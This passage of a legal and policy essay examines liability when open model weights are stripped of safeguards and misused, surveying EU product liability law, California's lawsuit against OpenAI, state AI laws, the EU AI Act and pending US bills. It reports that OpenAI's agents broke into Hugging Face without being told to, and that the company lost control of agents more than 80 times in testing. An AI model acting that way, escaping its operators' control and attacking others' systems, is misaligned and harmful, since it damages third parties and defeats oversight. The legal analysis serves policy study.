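Product liability concerns defects in a product rather than the conduct of its maker. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida held that a chatbot could count as one. But the law applies only to products sold or distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan concludes that it almost certainly excludes weights released without a commercial motive, and arguably includes weights that a company gives away for commercial advantage. The company in the hospital case hoped to attract customers to its paid services, so the law might apply to it.

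The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, that a company places on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. This would help the family, whose claim would probably fail in America for lack of proof.

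The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so it does not apply to a university that posts a model for research. The directive is less clear about a company that posts one to win customers. According to its preamble, supplying software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, with some exceptions. The preamble does not mention software that a company gives away to promote something else. A licence that restricts how people use the model would also weaken the company's claim to the exclusion, because the preamble describes open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute.

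If the directive applies, the hobbyist's change becomes the main issue. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer only if they do so commercially, which the hobbyist probably did not. The company could argue that its model was safe when released. The family could answer that the model was defective from the start, because anyone could remove its safeguards in an afternoon. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the criminals' role would not help the company if a court found a defect.

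Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The patient's family could sue, but the hospital could not recover the cost of rebuilding its network. The hospital would have to rely on national negligence law, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal to make fault-based AI claims easier to prove.

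### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, an attack he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

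If a court accepts that earlier incidents made the attack foreseeable, people who sue open-weight developers will want to use the same argument. They could cite crimes involving altered versions of a developer's previous model as evidence that it should have expected more such crimes. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The tug owners could similarly have argued that other tugs lacked radios too.

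However, the suit does not concern an open release, and it does not raise the hardest issues in the hospital case. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no stranger had altered them, no criminal had directed them, and the company could have shut them down. Investigators also know from OpenAI's records which models carried out the attack.

Bonta also makes different legal claims, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that the public shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld public nuisance liability for manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. Selling the paint would not have been enough without that promotion. Under that precedent, a developer that only publishes weights would be safer than one that recommends the model for a use it knows to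 be dangerous.

The state wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the penalties would total about $265,000 (53 × $2,500 × 2). A court could count the violations very differently, for example by the number of people misled, but the order may matter more than the money.

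### Laws that regulate capability instead of purpose

Lawsuits come after the harm, and Ramakrishnan warns that fear of being sued can discourage developers from investigating their own models or publishing what they find. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs. Several governments have started to do this, using computing power as a rough sign of capability. Their laws apply regardless of a model's purpose, so they avoid the difficulty that hacking-tool laws have with general-purpose software.

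California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with altered models most directly. It would have required developers to test for the risks of later modification and barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or an altered version, would enable a catastrophe. Responsibility would have passed to the modifier only if they spent at least $10 million on the changes. The hobbyist would have spent far less, so the company would have remained responsible. But the bill would have covered the hospital attack only if it caused mass casualties or comparable damage, and only the state could have sued the company.

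California did adopt SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 and requires much less. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations must publish information about them and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law treats open and closed models alike. It does not forbid releasing a model or entitle victims to compensation, although someone suing for negligence could use a company's failure to follow its plan as evidence.

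New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might have stopped some open releases. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

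The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open models from some duties. A provider that publishes its weights under a genuinely open licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers must give to regulators and to companies that build on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of those models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

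A voluntary code that the Commission published in 2025 explains what these duties involve. Its signatories agree that their safeguards should withstand attempts to fine-tune them away, taking into account how they release the model. Since no current method reliably achieves this for open weights, a provider that took this seriously might have to hold back a model with severely dangerous abilities. The AI Act therefore makes the original developer consider in advance what others might do with its model, but does not make it compensate their victims. Someone who modifies the model takes on duties too if they pass the separate threshold for modifiers.

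### The bills before Congress

Three bills on advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act matters most for civil claims. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promised civil penalties and emergency powers in an outline published on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties", in the words of Hashim and colleagues.

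That description fits the Hugging Face attack well, since nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in, but it fits the hospital attack poorly because the criminals intended what the model did. The family could argue that only the developer's intention counts, and that the company never wanted its model to attack a hospital. Accepting that argument would turn a rule about runaway AI into strict liability for almost any misuse. A court would also have to decide whether a copy retrained by a stranger is still one of the developer's models. Congress would do well to state whether the clause covers altered open weights.

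Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a regulator could consider beforehand what people might do with the weights. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach open weights that a stranger has changed? |
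|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed | Yes, unless the change was very expensive |
| SB 53, California | In force | Only through the developer's planning and reporting |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Only through the developer's planning and reporting |
| EU AI Act | In force for general models | Yes, before release, if the model poses systemic risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government could block the release; liability afterwards is unclear |
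| MONITOR Act | Bill | Mainly through approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Mainly through the power to block a dangerous model |

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, divides responsibility between base developers and modifiers more explicitly. It would make developers liable for defective designs, and it counts anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Claimants would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, according to the text on congress.wiki. The hospital patient's family would again be arguing about filtered data and tougher safeguards, but under a federal statute.

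A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball would treat whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. That would give base developers certainty, but it would often leave victims with a claim against someone who cannot be found or cannot pay.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, takes nearly the opposite view in a model bill for state legislatures. For five years after releasing weights, a developer would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from versions that other people derive from them. Another of the group's model bills (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. People in the field expect safeguards to be removed, so this exception would rarely protect a base developer from claims over a model like the hobbyist's.
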